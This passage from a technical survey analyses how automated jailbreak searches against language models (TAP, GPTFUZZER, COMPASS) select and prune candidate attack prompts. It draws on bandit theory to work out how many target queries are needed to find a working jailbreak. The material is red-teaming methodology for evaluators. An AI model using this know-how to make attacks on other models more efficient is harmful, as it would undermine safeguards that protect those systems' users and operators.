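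Playing dialogues forward estimates a branch's value from real outcomes. This directly accounts for attacks that succeed only in later turns, but it takes a lot of compute and the estimates are noisy. If 20% of a branch's continuations would succeed, four trial runs will all fail 41% of the time. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which searches dialogues containing images, limits the compute by playing each new branch forward for at most k turns and using the last score as the branch's value. Each turn takes one call each to the attacker, the target and the evaluator, so with k = 3, a new branch can take 12 calls, compared with three to score only its current reply.

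*COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this work with a prediction. It targets search agents, which are models that look up information over several steps, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each partial attempt is to end in a violation. This takes much less compute, but a biased estimate can mislead the search in the same direction every time, and the exploration bonus corrects that only through more visits to branches with low estimates. Shen and colleagues used the search to generate safety training data and measured how safe the trained agents became. They did not measure which attacks the search missed.

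Jao and Lampinen suggest, but haven't tested, reading the value from a probe where it clearly separates the branches and playing the dialogue forward only where the probe's scores are close. That would use the extra compute where pruning is most likely to remove the wrong branch.

### Selection rules compared at one budget

*GPTFUZZER* (2023) gives the most direct comparison of random choice and rules with an exploration bonus. Its search keeps a pool of reusable jailbreak templates and repeatedly picks one to modify. It tests each new template on 100 questions and adds it to the pool if it works on at least one. Each selection rule had a limit of 50,000 queries to Llama-2-7B-Chat, enough to test 500 templates.

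| Rule for picking a template | Success of the best template | Success of the best five together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 37% | 55% |
| Each in turn | 29% | 59% |
| Average reward plus bonus (UCB) | 55% | 81% |
| Modified UCT | 60% | 87% |

UCB applies the same idea as UCT to a flat list. The two rules that used the scores beat the two that ignored them by at least 18 points for the best template and at least 22 for the best five. The smaller differences are less reliable, and the first two rules rank in a different order in the two columns.

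Random choice did much worse here than in Jao and Lampinen's audits. One likely reason is that each template's score was an average over 100 replies, so it was far less noisy than a score based on one reply. The target was also hard to jailbreak, since the best human-written template worked on only 20% of the questions, so there was more to gain from finding the few templates worth modifying. This suggests that ranking helps most when success is rare and the search has enough compute to score templates reliably.

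The bonus didn't fully prevent the search from concentrating on one family of templates. *GPTFUZZER* reports that UCB produced an extremely lopsided tree, with most of the effort going to descendants of a few early successes. The modified UCT rule sometimes stops at an older template instead of continuing to the newest, and it gives less credit to successes deep in the tree. Reducing that credit spreads the search more widely, but it would hinder attacks that need many revisions.

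All four rules kept every template in the pool, so the comparison shows the effect of dividing queries well, not the harm from deleting candidates. It also uses only one model, from 2023. Zhang and colleagues compared methods more broadly, testing five multi-turn methods on 159 goals with fixed limits on turns, retries and queries. They found that the rules for continuing, retrying, restarting or stopping a conversation brought moderate gains, while the way a method wrote its prompts explained most of the variation in success. As the reruns of TAP with different attackers also suggested, a better selection rule can't make up for an attacker that rarely proposes anything promising. Zhang and colleagues measured success rates but did not continue the abandoned conversations, so their comparison doesn't show how many of those would have worked.

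## Bandit rules for dropping options early

The searches described above use widths and thresholds chosen by hand. Bandit theory offers rules for dropping options with proven limits on how often they drop the best one. In the fixed-confidence version of the problem, the player chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and keeps sampling until the evidence is strong enough to meet it. In the fixed-budget version, the player has a set number of samples and tries to make the error rate as low as possible.

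Most of the results below assume that each arm has a fixed true average, that its scores are independent, and that all scores lie between 0 and 1. A score s on TAP's ten-point scale becomes (s − 1)/9, so a gap of 0.2 equals 1.8 points. Revising a branch breaks the assumption of a fixed average, so these results apply most directly to repeated scoring of the same candidates before a single cut.

### How many scores a confident cut needs

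A confidence interval is a range around a measured average that contains the true average with a stated probability. The usual interval in bandit theory comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let X be one score of a branch, μ its true average and X̄ the mean of n scores. For any positive λ, Markov's inequality gives

P(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−λnε) · (E[e^(λ(X − μ))])^n

When scores lie between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most e^(λ²/8), so the right-hand side is at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8). This is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so the mean is off by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the interval

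X̄ ± √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

At α = 5%, a single score gives an interval of ±1.36, which is wider than the whole scale. Ten scores give ±0.43, and 100 scores give ±0.14.

If each of these intervals had a 5% chance of missing its true average, two of 40 branches would miss on average. The standard correction divides the 5% by 40, because the chance of at least one miss is no more than the sum of the individual chances. With ten scores per branch, this widens the interval from ±0.43 to ±0.61. The increase is modest because the width depends only on the logarithm of the number of branches. The paper that introduced *lil' UCB*, another bandit algorithm, attributes the log(n) term in many earlier intervals to this correction, where n is the number of arms (here, branches). Its own analysis is tighter because it allows wider intervals for arms whose true averages are far below the best arm's.

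If every measured average is within 0.1 of the truth, a branch whose true average is 0.2 below the best can't overtake it. For 40 branches and a 5% error limit, this takes

ln(2 × 40 / 0.05) / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 369

scores per branch, or about 14,800 in all. This is the simplest rule analysed by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. (Their printed algorithm takes twice as many samples, but their proof needs only 369.) TAP has at most 40 candidates in a round and scores each one once.

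Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. The earlier example had noise of 2.2 points, or about 0.25 on this scale. Normally distributed noise of that size would require far fewer scores, and comparing each branch directly with the best one, instead of requiring 40 accurate intervals, would reduce the number further.

| Method of calculation | Scores per branch | Scores for 40 branches |
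| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding intervals, any scores from 0 to 1 | 369 | 14,760 |
| Similar intervals, normal noise of 0.25 | 93 | 3,720 |
| Direct comparison with the best, normal noise of 0.25 | 29 | 1,160 |
| TAP's actual use | 1 | 40 |

The number of scores needed per branch depends much more on the gap than on the number of branches. In the first row, doubling the number of branches to 80 raises it from 369 to 404. Halving the gap to 0.1 instead raises it to 1,476.

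### Successive elimination

A single fixed look requires a guess at the gap in advance, and it spends as much on hopeless branches as on close rivals. Even-Dar and colleagues' successive elimination avoids both problems by checking the intervals as the scores come in:

1. Score every remaining branch once more and update its average.
2. Calculate the half-width of the intervals, α_t = √(ln(cKt²/δ) / t). Here t is the number of scores per branch so far, K is the number of branches at the start, δ is the error limit and c is a constant of about 4.
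3. Drop every branch whose average is at least 2α_t below the leader's.
4. Repeat until one branch remains.

Step 3 drops a branch only when its whole interval lies below the leader's. As long as every interval contains its branch's true average, this rule can't drop the best branch.

The t² in the formula corrects for repeated looks. Each look is another chance for an interval to miss, and an uncorrected rule would eventually make a mistake if it looked often enough. The correction gives the first look the largest share of the error limit, the second a quarter as much, the third a ninth, and so on. The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only 1.64, so the total error stays below δ however long the rule runs. (The published half-width is wider than this argument requires. Dividing it by √2 still keeps the total error below 5% for c = 4, and the figures below use that narrower version.)

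With 40 branches and a 5% limit, successive elimination typically needs about 1,100 scores per branch to drop a rival with a gap of 0.2, three times as many as a single fixed look. It can drop a rival with a gap of 0.6 after about 95 scores per branch. If all 39 rivals have a gap of 0.2, successive elimination uses about 44,000 scores in total and the fixed look uses 14,800. If one rival has a gap of 0.2 and the other 38 have a gap of 0.6, successive elimination uses about 5,800. It therefore saves compute when most branches are clearly worse than the leader.

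If all candidates tie, for example because each draws a refusal that scores 1, this rule never drops a branch. The search then makes no false discards, but it saves no compute. Even-Dar and colleagues suggest stopping once the survivors have enough scores that the leader is probably within a chosen tolerance of the best candidate.

Successive elimination may never stop, even when the best arm is unique. An unlucky start can eliminate the best arm and leave two others with equal true averages, whose intervals may never separate. *Fixing the Loose Brake* (2024) proves that successive elimination can run forever with a constant probability. It proposes repeating a fixed-budget rule and doubling the budget each time, which makes the chance of a very long run fall exponentially. An evaluator who uses successive elimination in a red-teaming tool should at least set a maximum number of scores.

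Even-Dar and colleagues also describe median elimination, which drops the worse half of the arms in each round and aims only to keep a nearly best arm. The number of scores it needs grows in proportion to K, without the extra factor of log K. This matches the best possible rate up to a constant, but the constant is very large. With 40 branches, a tolerance of 0.2 and a 5% error limit, the first round alone takes 7,660 scores per branch, compared with 369 per branch for the entire simple rule.

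### The least that any rule can spend

The cost of successive elimination is roughly the sum of 1/gap² over the arms, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved that no rule can escape this dependence on the gaps. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ and the error limit δ is at most 15%, any rule that keeps to the limit on every problem of this kind needs an average of at least

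2σ² · (Σ 1/gap²) · ln(1/(2.4δ))

pulls. The sum includes the best arm, whose gap is its distance from the second best.

The proof compares the real problem with a hypothetical one in which the value of a single losing arm is raised just above the best. A rule that works on every problem must give different answers in the two cases, so it must sample that arm often enough to tell them apart reliably. The number of samples needed grows with 1/gap². The sum comes from repeating the argument for each arm and adding the results.

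Picking the best of 40 branches with a 5% error limit takes at least about 265 scores if the other branches are all 0.2 below the best and the noise is 0.25. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) derives a tighter bound, which raises the minimum to about 435. TAP's 40 scores are therefore less than a tenth of what even an ideal rule would need in this example.

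Garivier and Kaufmann's bound also gives the best way to divide the pulls. With 39 equally bad rivals, the leader should get about √39 ≈ 6.2 times as many pulls as each rival, because every comparison involves the leader. Successive elimination pulls all surviving options equally, so it samples the leader too little. Garivier and Kaufmann's own rule tracks the ideal proportions as its estimates improve.

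*FIESTA* (Moss, Moore and colleagues, 2019) argues that these guarantees are of limited use for choosing among a few dozen options, because they describe what happens as the number of pulls becomes very large. For choosing among language-processing models whose test scores vary between runs, it recommends top-two Thompson sampling, which keeps a running probability that each option is the best. The method repeatedly draws two different options according to those probabilities and tests one of them at random, stopping when one option's probability exceeds the chosen confidence level. It never deletes an option, so later tests can correct an unlucky start. However, the stated confidence depends on the assumed shape of the noise, which *FIESTA* takes to be a normal distribution. That fits poorly when most scores are 1.

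### Successive rejects and sequential halving

A red-teaming run usually has a limited amount of compute, so the fixed-budget version is closer to practice. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced successive rejects, which drops one arm at a time. With K arms and n pulls, it has K − 1 phases. By the end of phase k, every surviving arm has had

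n_k = ⌈(n − K) / (L · (K + 1 − k))⌉

pulls, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K and the brackets mean rounding up. The rule then drops the arm with the lowest average. With 32 branches and 320 pulls, L is 3.56. The first branch goes after three scores each, and the last two branches have 41 scores each when the final choice is made.

*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduces sequential halving, which drops the worse half of the surviving arms after each round. The method divides the budget equally among log₂ K rounds, where K is the initial number of arms, and divides each round's share equally among the surviving arms. With 32 branches as the arms and a budget of 320 pulls, there are five rounds of 64 pulls.

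| Round | Branches | Scores per branch | Running total per survivor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 | 62 |

Each finalist gets 62 scores, compared with ten per branch under equal allocation, but the first cut is based on only two scores per branch. Some versions rank branches by all their scores so far, and others use only those from the current round.

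The benefit depends on how much the gaps vary. Audibert and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

H₂ = max over i of i/Δ_i²

where Δ_i is the gap of the i-th best arm, and the two best arms share the same gap. For successive rejects, the pulls needed grow roughly with H₂ times a logarithmic factor. For equal allocation, they grow with K divided by the square of the smallest gap. If all 31 rivals have a gap of 0.3, both measures are 356. If one rival has a gap of 0.1 and 30 have a gap of 0.5, H₂ is only 200, while the measure for equal allocation is 3,200. With two arms, equal allocation is already the best choice, so successive rejects reduces to it.

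Audibert and colleagues also tested a rule that uses an exploration bonus, as UCT does in the tree searches described earlier. Standard bonus rules are designed to maximize total reward during the search, and they test the current leader so often that their chance of misidentifying the best arm falls slowly. A larger bonus fixes this, but its ideal size depends on the unknown gaps between the arms' average scores. If the bonus is too small, the rule may never return to the best arm after a few unlucky scores.

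### What the error bounds show at 320 pulls

Karnin and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that sequential halving loses the best arm. As restated by Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, it is

3 log₂ K · exp(−n / (8 H₂ log₂ K))

The constants 3 and 8 follow from Hoeffding's inequality. In a round with r arms left, each arm gets t = n/(r log₂ K) pulls, so an arm with gap Δ scores at least as high as the best arm with probability at most e^(−tΔ²/2). The best arm is eliminated only if at least r/2 arms score at least as high. At most r/4 of those can be in the top quarter of the true ranking, so at least r/4 must be among the other 3r/4 arms, which is a third of them.

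By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most three times the chance for a single such arm, which explains the 3. Each of these arms has a gap at least as large as the arm ranked r/4. Writing r as four times that rank turns the 2 in the exponent into an 8. Adding the chances over log₂ K rounds gives the full bound. (A sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality would replace the 8 with a 4.)

For 32 branches, 320 pulls and gaps of 0.3, the bound is

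3 × 5 × exp(−320 / (8 × 356 × 5)) ≈ 14.7

A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about this search. The sharper constant lowers the bound only to 14.3, and the corresponding bound for successive rejects is about 395. The halving bound doesn't fall to 5% until about 81,000 pulls, or more than 2,500 per branch.

The rule may still work well. The next table gives the chance of finding the best of 32 branches with 320 scores, assuming normal noise and halving based only on the current round's scores.

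| Rivals | Noise | Equal allocation | Sequential halving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 31 are 0.3 worse | 0.25 | 94% | 94% |
| All 31 are 0.3 worse | 0.5 | 45% | 63% |
| One is 0.1 worse, 30 are 0.5 worse | 0.25 | 81% | 94% |

Halving has no advantage in the first row because most of its 6% error comes from the first cut, which offsets the gain from measuring the finalists more carefully. Halving helps most in the last row because it quickly removes the 30 poor branches and spends the rest of the budget on the one close comparison. The bound stays above 14 in all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish the search that fails 6% of the time from the one that fails 37% of the time.

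Simulation can estimate error rates that are harder to calculate. An evaluator can give the simulated branches scores from real logs, including the ties and occasional high values, and count how often each rule loses the best branch. Simulated error rates can be far from the theoretical bounds. Audibert and colleagues ran one simulation with 20 arms, a gap of 0.1 between the best arm and every rival, and 2,000 pulls. The bound on the probability of error for successive rejects is about 138 in this case, but every error rate they plotted was below 50%.

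Across seven such problems, successive rejects clearly beat both equal allocation and a rule based on Hoeffding intervals. A version of the bonus rule that estimated the difficulty as it went did even better, but it has no proven guarantee. Audibert and colleagues suggest that successive rejects is too rigid because it keeps sampling an obviously losing arm until the phase ends.

A simulation tests the rule only under the score distributions that the evaluator assumed. Ten thousand runs can measure a 6% error rate to within about half a percentage point, but if the real score gaps are half as large as the simulated ones, the rule's actual error rate could be far from 6%.

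### The price of not knowing the gaps

With fixed confidence, a rule can start without knowing the gaps and simply run longer if they turn out to be small. A fixed-budget rule can't do this, and Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that it pays for its ignorance. Let H be the sum of 1/gap² over the losing arms. For any rule with a budget of T pulls, there is at least one problem on which the error is at least

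(1/6) · exp(−400T / (H ln K))

A rule that is given H can achieve an error of order exp(−T/H), with a different constant in the exponent. Without H, the necessary budget can be larger by a factor of order ln K, which is about 3.5 for 32 branches. This factor cannot always be avoided, though many researchers had expected that it could be. Successive rejects needs no more than this larger budget, up to constants, so no rule without H can improve on its rate across all problems.

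The result describes how the number of pulls needed grows, and it can't be used to estimate the error rate of a jailbreak search. For 32 branches, the proof covers problems with H up to some limit of at least 11,264. An H of 11,264 would mean gaps of about 0.05 if all rivals were equally bad. The proof also requires a budget of nearly three million pulls, at which the guaranteed minimum error is less than e^(−29,000). *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) adds that the bound holds for at least one problem in a known collection of K, not for every problem, so a rule may do better on the one it faces.

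Fixed confidence and fixed budget compare differently when there are only two arms. Kaufmann and colleagues show that the two are equally hard when the noise is normal with known variances, but fixed confidence is harder for yes-or-no scores.

### Keeping several branches

TAP keeps ten branches at each cut, so it more closely matches top-m identification, the problem of finding the m arms with the highest averages. The gap for an arm in the top m is now how far its average is above that of the arm ranked m + 1, and the gap for any other arm is how far its average is below that of the arm ranked m. Kaufmann and colleagues' lower bound for normal noise keeps the same form with these new gaps.

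Suppose 40 branches have true averages spaced 0.02 apart, from 0.10 to 0.88. With noise of 0.25 and a 5% error limit, any rule needs at least about 2,100 scores on average to identify the top ten. Most of those scores are used to distinguish branches near the cutoff, such as the tenth and eleventh.

Much of that effort is wasted in a jailbreak search, because replacing the tenth-best branch with the eleventh does little harm. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a relaxed version that accepts any arm within a chosen tolerance of the m-th best. In this example, a tolerance of 0.1 would let the search keep any of the top 15 branches. But ten acceptable branches may still not include the best one, so an evaluator who cares mainly about the strongest branch should measure how often the search keeps it.

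Successive accepts and rejects is a fixed-budget rule for finding the top m arms. At the end of each phase, it takes the arm that appears furthest from the boundary and accepts it if it is above or rejects it if it is below. It stops measuring accepted arms and spends the remaining pulls on the undecided ones. Kaufmann and colleagues report that its sample complexity is at most of order 8 log(K) times the sum of 1/gap². A tree search could use the same idea, since a branch that is clearly among the best ten needs no further scoring before the cut.

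Finding one good arm is also easier when many are good. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) analyses sequential halving when any arm close to the best is acceptable, and its upper bound on the chance of failure shrinks as the number of good arms grows. In the second row of the halving table, the first cut drops a single good branch about 20% of the time. If four of the 32 branches were equally good, the chance of dropping all four at that cut would be well under 1%, assuming their errors were independent.

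### Branches with different amounts of noise

Scores may barely vary on a branch that always draws the same refusal, while a borderline branch may swing between refusal and full compliance. Equal allocation then takes more samples than necessary from the first branch and too few from the second. Lalitha and colleagues adapted sequential halving to unequal variances by always sampling the arm whose average is least certain within each round, which gives each arm pulls in proportion to its variance.

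Suppose a round has 40 scores to divide among four branches, two with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and two with 0.3. The rule gives the quieter branches two scores each and the noisier ones 18 each, so that all four averages have a standard error of 0.07. If every branch got ten scores, the standard error would be 0.03 for the quieter branches and 0.09 for the noisier ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best way to split pulls between two arms is in proportion to their standard deviations. Equal sampling needs up to twice as many pulls as this split, but only 1.25 times as many when the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3. Lalitha and colleagues' rule samples in proportion to variance, which leaves the difference between two averages exactly as uncertain as equal sampling does. The rule therefore brings no gain over equal sampling in the last round of halving, when only two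 branches remain.

A search has to estimate the noise from only a few scores. If two replies from a branch both receive a 1, its estimated noise is zero, so a naive rule would stop sampling it and could discard a prompt that works one time in ten. Lalitha and colleagues' second rule avoids this by using a high estimate of each variance, but it needs many initial scores. For 32 branches and 320 pulls, their guarantee requires about 38 scores per branch before the rule can adapt, which would take more than 1,200 scores in the first round alone.

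Using the actual noise also gives a better error bound. If every branch has known noise of 0.25 and every rival has a gap of 0.3, Lalitha and colleagues' bound on the error probability is 4.9 at 320 pulls and falls to 0.05 at about 2,400. That is still too many pulls for the example, but it is much closer to a realistic budget than the 81,000 that the general bound requires.

### Hedging over how early to cut

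The rules so far assume that a branch's average score approaches a fixed value as more scores are added, at a speed that probability theory can predict. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) assumes only that each arm's score eventually settles, at an unknown speed. The paper is about choosing settings for training machine-learning models, where a pull is some additional training. A pull could also be another turn in a jailbreak conversation.

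Under this assumption, no rule can prove that an arm is not the best, because its score might still change. A comparison between two arms is safe once each score differs from its final value by less than half the gap between the two final scores. In the earlier two-branch example, branch A scored 0.3 on every turn and branch B scored 0, 0.2 and 0.9. The final gap is 0.6, so B's score has to come within 0.3 of 0.9, which happens only on the third turn. A cut after the first or second turn would drop B.

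Jamieson and Talwalkar show that sequential halving, which they call successive halving, finds the best arm if the budget is large enough for the scores to settle. The method doesn't require an estimate of how fast they settle, but its output doesn't show whether the budget was large enough.

The number of evaluator calls can also matter. If the search can extend a conversation without scoring each reply, equal allocation needs only 32 evaluations for 32 branches, one per branch at the end. Jamieson and Talwalkar count at most 65 for sequential halving and 528 for successive rejects. Equal allocation loses this advantage when the search has to score every reply to average out noise.

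Hyperband, a later method for tuning machine-learning systems, runs sequential halving several times with similar budgets to avoid relying on a single choice of when to make the first cut. The first run starts with many options and cuts them early, and later runs start with fewer options and test each one longer before cutting. The following schedule halves the number of branches at each cut and allows up to 16 scores per branch in a round.

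| Run | Branches at the start | Scores per branch before the first cut | Total scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 80 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 72 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 68 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 72 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 (no earlier cut) | 80 |

The first run has the best chance if early scores are informative, because it tries the most branches, while the last run protects branches that improve late if early scores are misleading. The run that best suits the target gets only about a fifth of the 372 scores, so Hyperband makes sense when the evaluator doesn't know how reliable early scores are. The evaluator could use logs from similar targets to find which run tends to succeed, then give that schedule more of the budget.

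### Sharing one budget among many goals

A red-teaming run typically has dozens of goals, each with its own set of branches. Each goal is a separate bandit, and the search has to divide its trials among them. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (Stephenson, Newcombe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of problem with games in place of goals and game-playing programs in place of branches. Its rule picks the next trial from all the game-program pairs, choosing the one that could most reduce the average loss from picking the wrong program. On two large collections of games, the rule substantially reduced both the average loss and the share of wrong choices compared with earlier rules.

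Successive rejects and sequential halving fit this setting less well, as Stephenson and colleagues point out. Both require the number of pulls to be set in advance and split it equally among the bandits. A jailbreak search stops working on a goal as soon as it succeeds, so the compute left for the other goals is unpredictable. One remedy is to repeat short runs of sequential halving and carry the scores over between runs. Another is to start with a small budget and double it whenever the search fails. Jamieson and Talwalkar note that if the search can reuse its earlier work, doubling uses at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

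Stephenson and colleagues also criticise an older rule that concentrates its trials on near-ties. If several programs win the same game every time, further trials to find the best of them are wasted. Jailbreak search can waste trials in the same way when several branches for one goal score almost equally well. The search would gain more by moving to a goal where the choice of branch could still change the result.

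## Where jailbreak search departs from the standard bandit problem

Most of the elimination rules in the previous section are designed to find the arm with the best average. They assume a fixed set of unrelated arms whose averages never change, and scores that are right on average. Jailbreak search violates all of these assumptions. Bandit researchers have studied variants for most of these violations, but each guarantee requires a new assumption that a jailbreak search may also violate.

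### Any working attack will do

A tester who wants to know whether a target can be jailbroken doesn't need the best prompt, so ranking several that work about equally well is wasted effort.

*Good Arm Identification via Bandit Feedback* (Kano, Honda and colleagues, 2017) defines a good arm as one whose average reward is at or above a set threshold. Its rule keeps testing the arm with the highest average plus an exploration bonus. It reports an arm as good once the arm's whole confidence interval lies above the threshold, and drops the arm if the whole interval falls below. *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier, 2016) studies a related problem with a fixed budget. That problem requires sorting every arm into above or below the threshold, which a jailbreak search rarely needs to do.

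Kano and colleagues' confidence intervals work poorly when successes are rare. With 40 prompts, a threshold of 10% and a 5% error limit, their rule needs eight replies to accept a prompt that always succeeds, but about 1,100 to drop one that never does. Dropping a prompt takes so many replies because the rule uses Hoeffding intervals, widened to allow for repeated looks at all 40 prompts.

A simpler rule drops a prompt after m replies without a success. If the prompt's true success rate is p, the chance that all m replies fail is (1 − p)^m. This is at most 5% when

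m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The last column of the table assumes that the evaluator misses 23.6% of true jailbreaks at random, the rate Timm and colleagues measured for their own evaluator.

| True success rate | Failed replies needed, perfect evaluator | Failed replies needed, evaluator with misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 10% | 29 | 38 |
| 1% | 299 | 391 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,920 |

The rule needs no correction for the number of prompts if the tester wants only one success. Suppose at least one of 40 prompts works 10% of the time. If the tester collects 29 replies to each prompt, the chance of missing every working prompt is at most 5%, and additional working prompts only lower that chance.

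However, the rule tests the prompt but not its descendants. A prompt that fails 299 times may be one revision away from working. The search could instead write 29 separate revisions of the prompt and sample one reply to each. If all 29 fail, a new revision is unlikely to have even a 10% chance of working on its first try, but revising one of them again might still succeed.

Finding a good arm also takes far fewer samples than ruling one out. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, derive the minimum for deciding whether the lowest of several averages is below a threshold. Reversed for the highest average and a threshold γ, the expected number of samples is at least

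- c / d(μ*, γ) if the best arm's average μ* is above the threshold
- c · Σ 1/d(μ_a, γ), summed over all arms, if every average μ_a is below it

Here c is about 2.65 for a 5% error limit, and d measures how easily samples distinguish two success rates:

d(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − y))

With a threshold of 10%, confirming a prompt that works half the time takes at least about five replies if we already know which prompt to test, and more in a real search. Ruling out 40 prompts that never work takes a total of at least about 1,000 replies, and the zero-success rule uses 1,160.

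Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a rule called Murphy sampling, which approaches the minimum in both cases as the error limit shrinks. Applied to jailbreaks, it would always assume that some prompt's success rate is above the threshold, draw a plausible set of success rates on that assumption, and test the prompt with the highest rate in that set.

Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, found a similar contrast between finding an arm close to the best and proving that it is close. If m of n arms are good enough, a search needs to try only about n/m arms to find one. Proving that an arm is close to the best requires sampling every arm at least once, because an untested arm might be much better. They simulated a contest with 9,061 cartoon captions that readers had voted funny or unfunny. A standard rule needed several million votes to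 certify that its choice was within 0.32 of the best. Their own rule settled on good captions orders of magnitude sooner than the standard rule did.

A jailbreak search can skip this certification, because one confirmed success is enough.

### One high score can beat a good average

Suppose prompt A always scores 5 out of 10, while prompt B scores 1 on 95% of replies and 10, a jailbreak, on the other 5%. A's average is 5 and B's is 1.45, so a rule that selects the prompt with the highest average picks A and never finds a jailbreak. Sampling 40 replies to B would give an 87% chance of finding at least one.

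In extreme bandits, also called max K-armed bandits, only the highest single reward counts. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, measure a rule by its extreme regret, which is the expected highest reward from always playing the best arm for this purpose minus the rule's own expected highest reward. *The Max K-Armed Bandit* (2015) instead aims to return one sample within a chosen tolerance of the best possible reward, with a set confidence. On TAP's scale, a jailbreak search would need a tolerance below one point, because a 9 doesn't count as a success.

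Guarantees are weaker for the highest single reward than for the average. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (2021) reports an earlier proof that, even in the long run, no rule is certain to match an oracle that always plays the single best arm. Positive results depend on how quickly high rewards become rare in the tail of each arm's distribution. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits* (2022), the Max-Median rule has a strong guarantee for tails that shrink exponentially and a weaker one for tails that shrink more slowly, such as polynomial tails.

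Scores that stop at 10 don't have such tails. The search needs to find the arm most likely to score a 10, so it could count each 10 as 1 and everything else as 0, then use an ordinary bandit rule. (*Max K-armed bandit* (2017) partly reduces the problem with heavy-tailed rewards to the ordinary one as well.) But then all candidates tie until one succeeds, as in the yes-or-no version of TAP. Ignoring the lower scores helps with prompts A and B, where they were misleading, but not in a search where a 7 usually leads to a 10 after another revision.

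### New candidates keep arriving

A bandit rule usually starts with all its arms, while an attacker model can always write another prompt. In the infinitely-many-armed bandit problem, the player can pull a known arm again or draw a new one from a reservoir. Carpentier and Valko (2015), in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, assume that the share of arms within ε of the best possible average is roughly proportional to ε^β. A larger β means near-best arms are scarcer. If 10% of arms are within 0.1 of the best, then 1% are within 0.01 when β is 1, but only 0.01% when β is 3.

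The rule sets the number of arms it draws based on the budget and β, then tests those arms with an exploration bonus. The gap between the average of the arm it returns and the best possible average shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) for n pulls if β is below 2, meaning near-best arms are common, and as n^(−1/β) if β is above 2. Halving the gap therefore takes about four times as many pulls when β is below 2 and about eight times as many when β is 3. No rule can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors.

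These results hold only if new arms are independent draws from a fixed reservoir. Best-of-N nearly meets this condition because its tries are independent. In a tree search, new candidates descend from those that survived pruning, so each pruning step changes the reservoir and the guarantee no longer applies.

Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, study a simpler reservoir, a bag with two kinds of biased coin. A share α of the coins are heavy, with a high chance θ₁ of heads, and the rest are light, with a lower chance θ₀. For a jailbreak search, θ₀ could be the rate of false alarms on prompts that don't work. The paper quotes an upper limit on the average number of flips needed to find a heavy coin with error probability δ, if all three parameters are known:

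16/(θ₁ − θ₀)² · ((1 − α)/α + ln((1 − α)(1 − δ)/(αδ)))

Suppose the evaluator flags 30% of replies to working prompts and 2% of replies to the others. If δ is 5%, the limit is about 5,100 replies when 5% of prompts work and about 9,300 when 2.5% do. The constant of 16 is loose, but the number of replies any rule needs must grow at least in proportion to 1/α. Jamieson and colleagues also give rules that don't require the parameters as inputs. They prove that when the two kinds of coin are hard to tell apart, flipping every coin the same number of times can take far more flips than stopping early on unpromising coins.

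Being able to draw replacements also changes when a pruning rule should be strict. Successive elimination is most cautious at the start, when it has the least evidence. A rule in *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration for Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2023) is instead strictest at the start. It tests one arm at a time and rejects it if its average falls below a threshold that starts high and gradually drops. Wrongly discarding a good arm early does little harm if another will soon turn up, but it is more serious for an attacker that has produced one promising branch in 200 attempts and may not produce another before the budget runs out.

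*Box Thirding* (2026) handles budgets that are unknown in advance and may be too small to test every arm once. It suspends weaker candidates instead of deleting them early, and tests the promising ones more. A jailbreak search could do the same with little overhead, since a suspended branch is only stored text.

### Revision changes the arm

Each revision can make a branch better or worse, whereas an arm in the standard bandit problem has a fixed average reward. Rising bandits allow for improvement. In *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits*, Mussi, Montenegro and colleagues (2023) assume that an arm's average never falls as the player pulls it and that each gain is no larger than the one before. The best arm is the one that would have the highest average if it received the whole budget, so the best arm can depend on the budget. For example, a branch that starts well but soon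 levels off may be best with a budget of five rounds, while a branch that improves more slowly may be best with a budget of 50.

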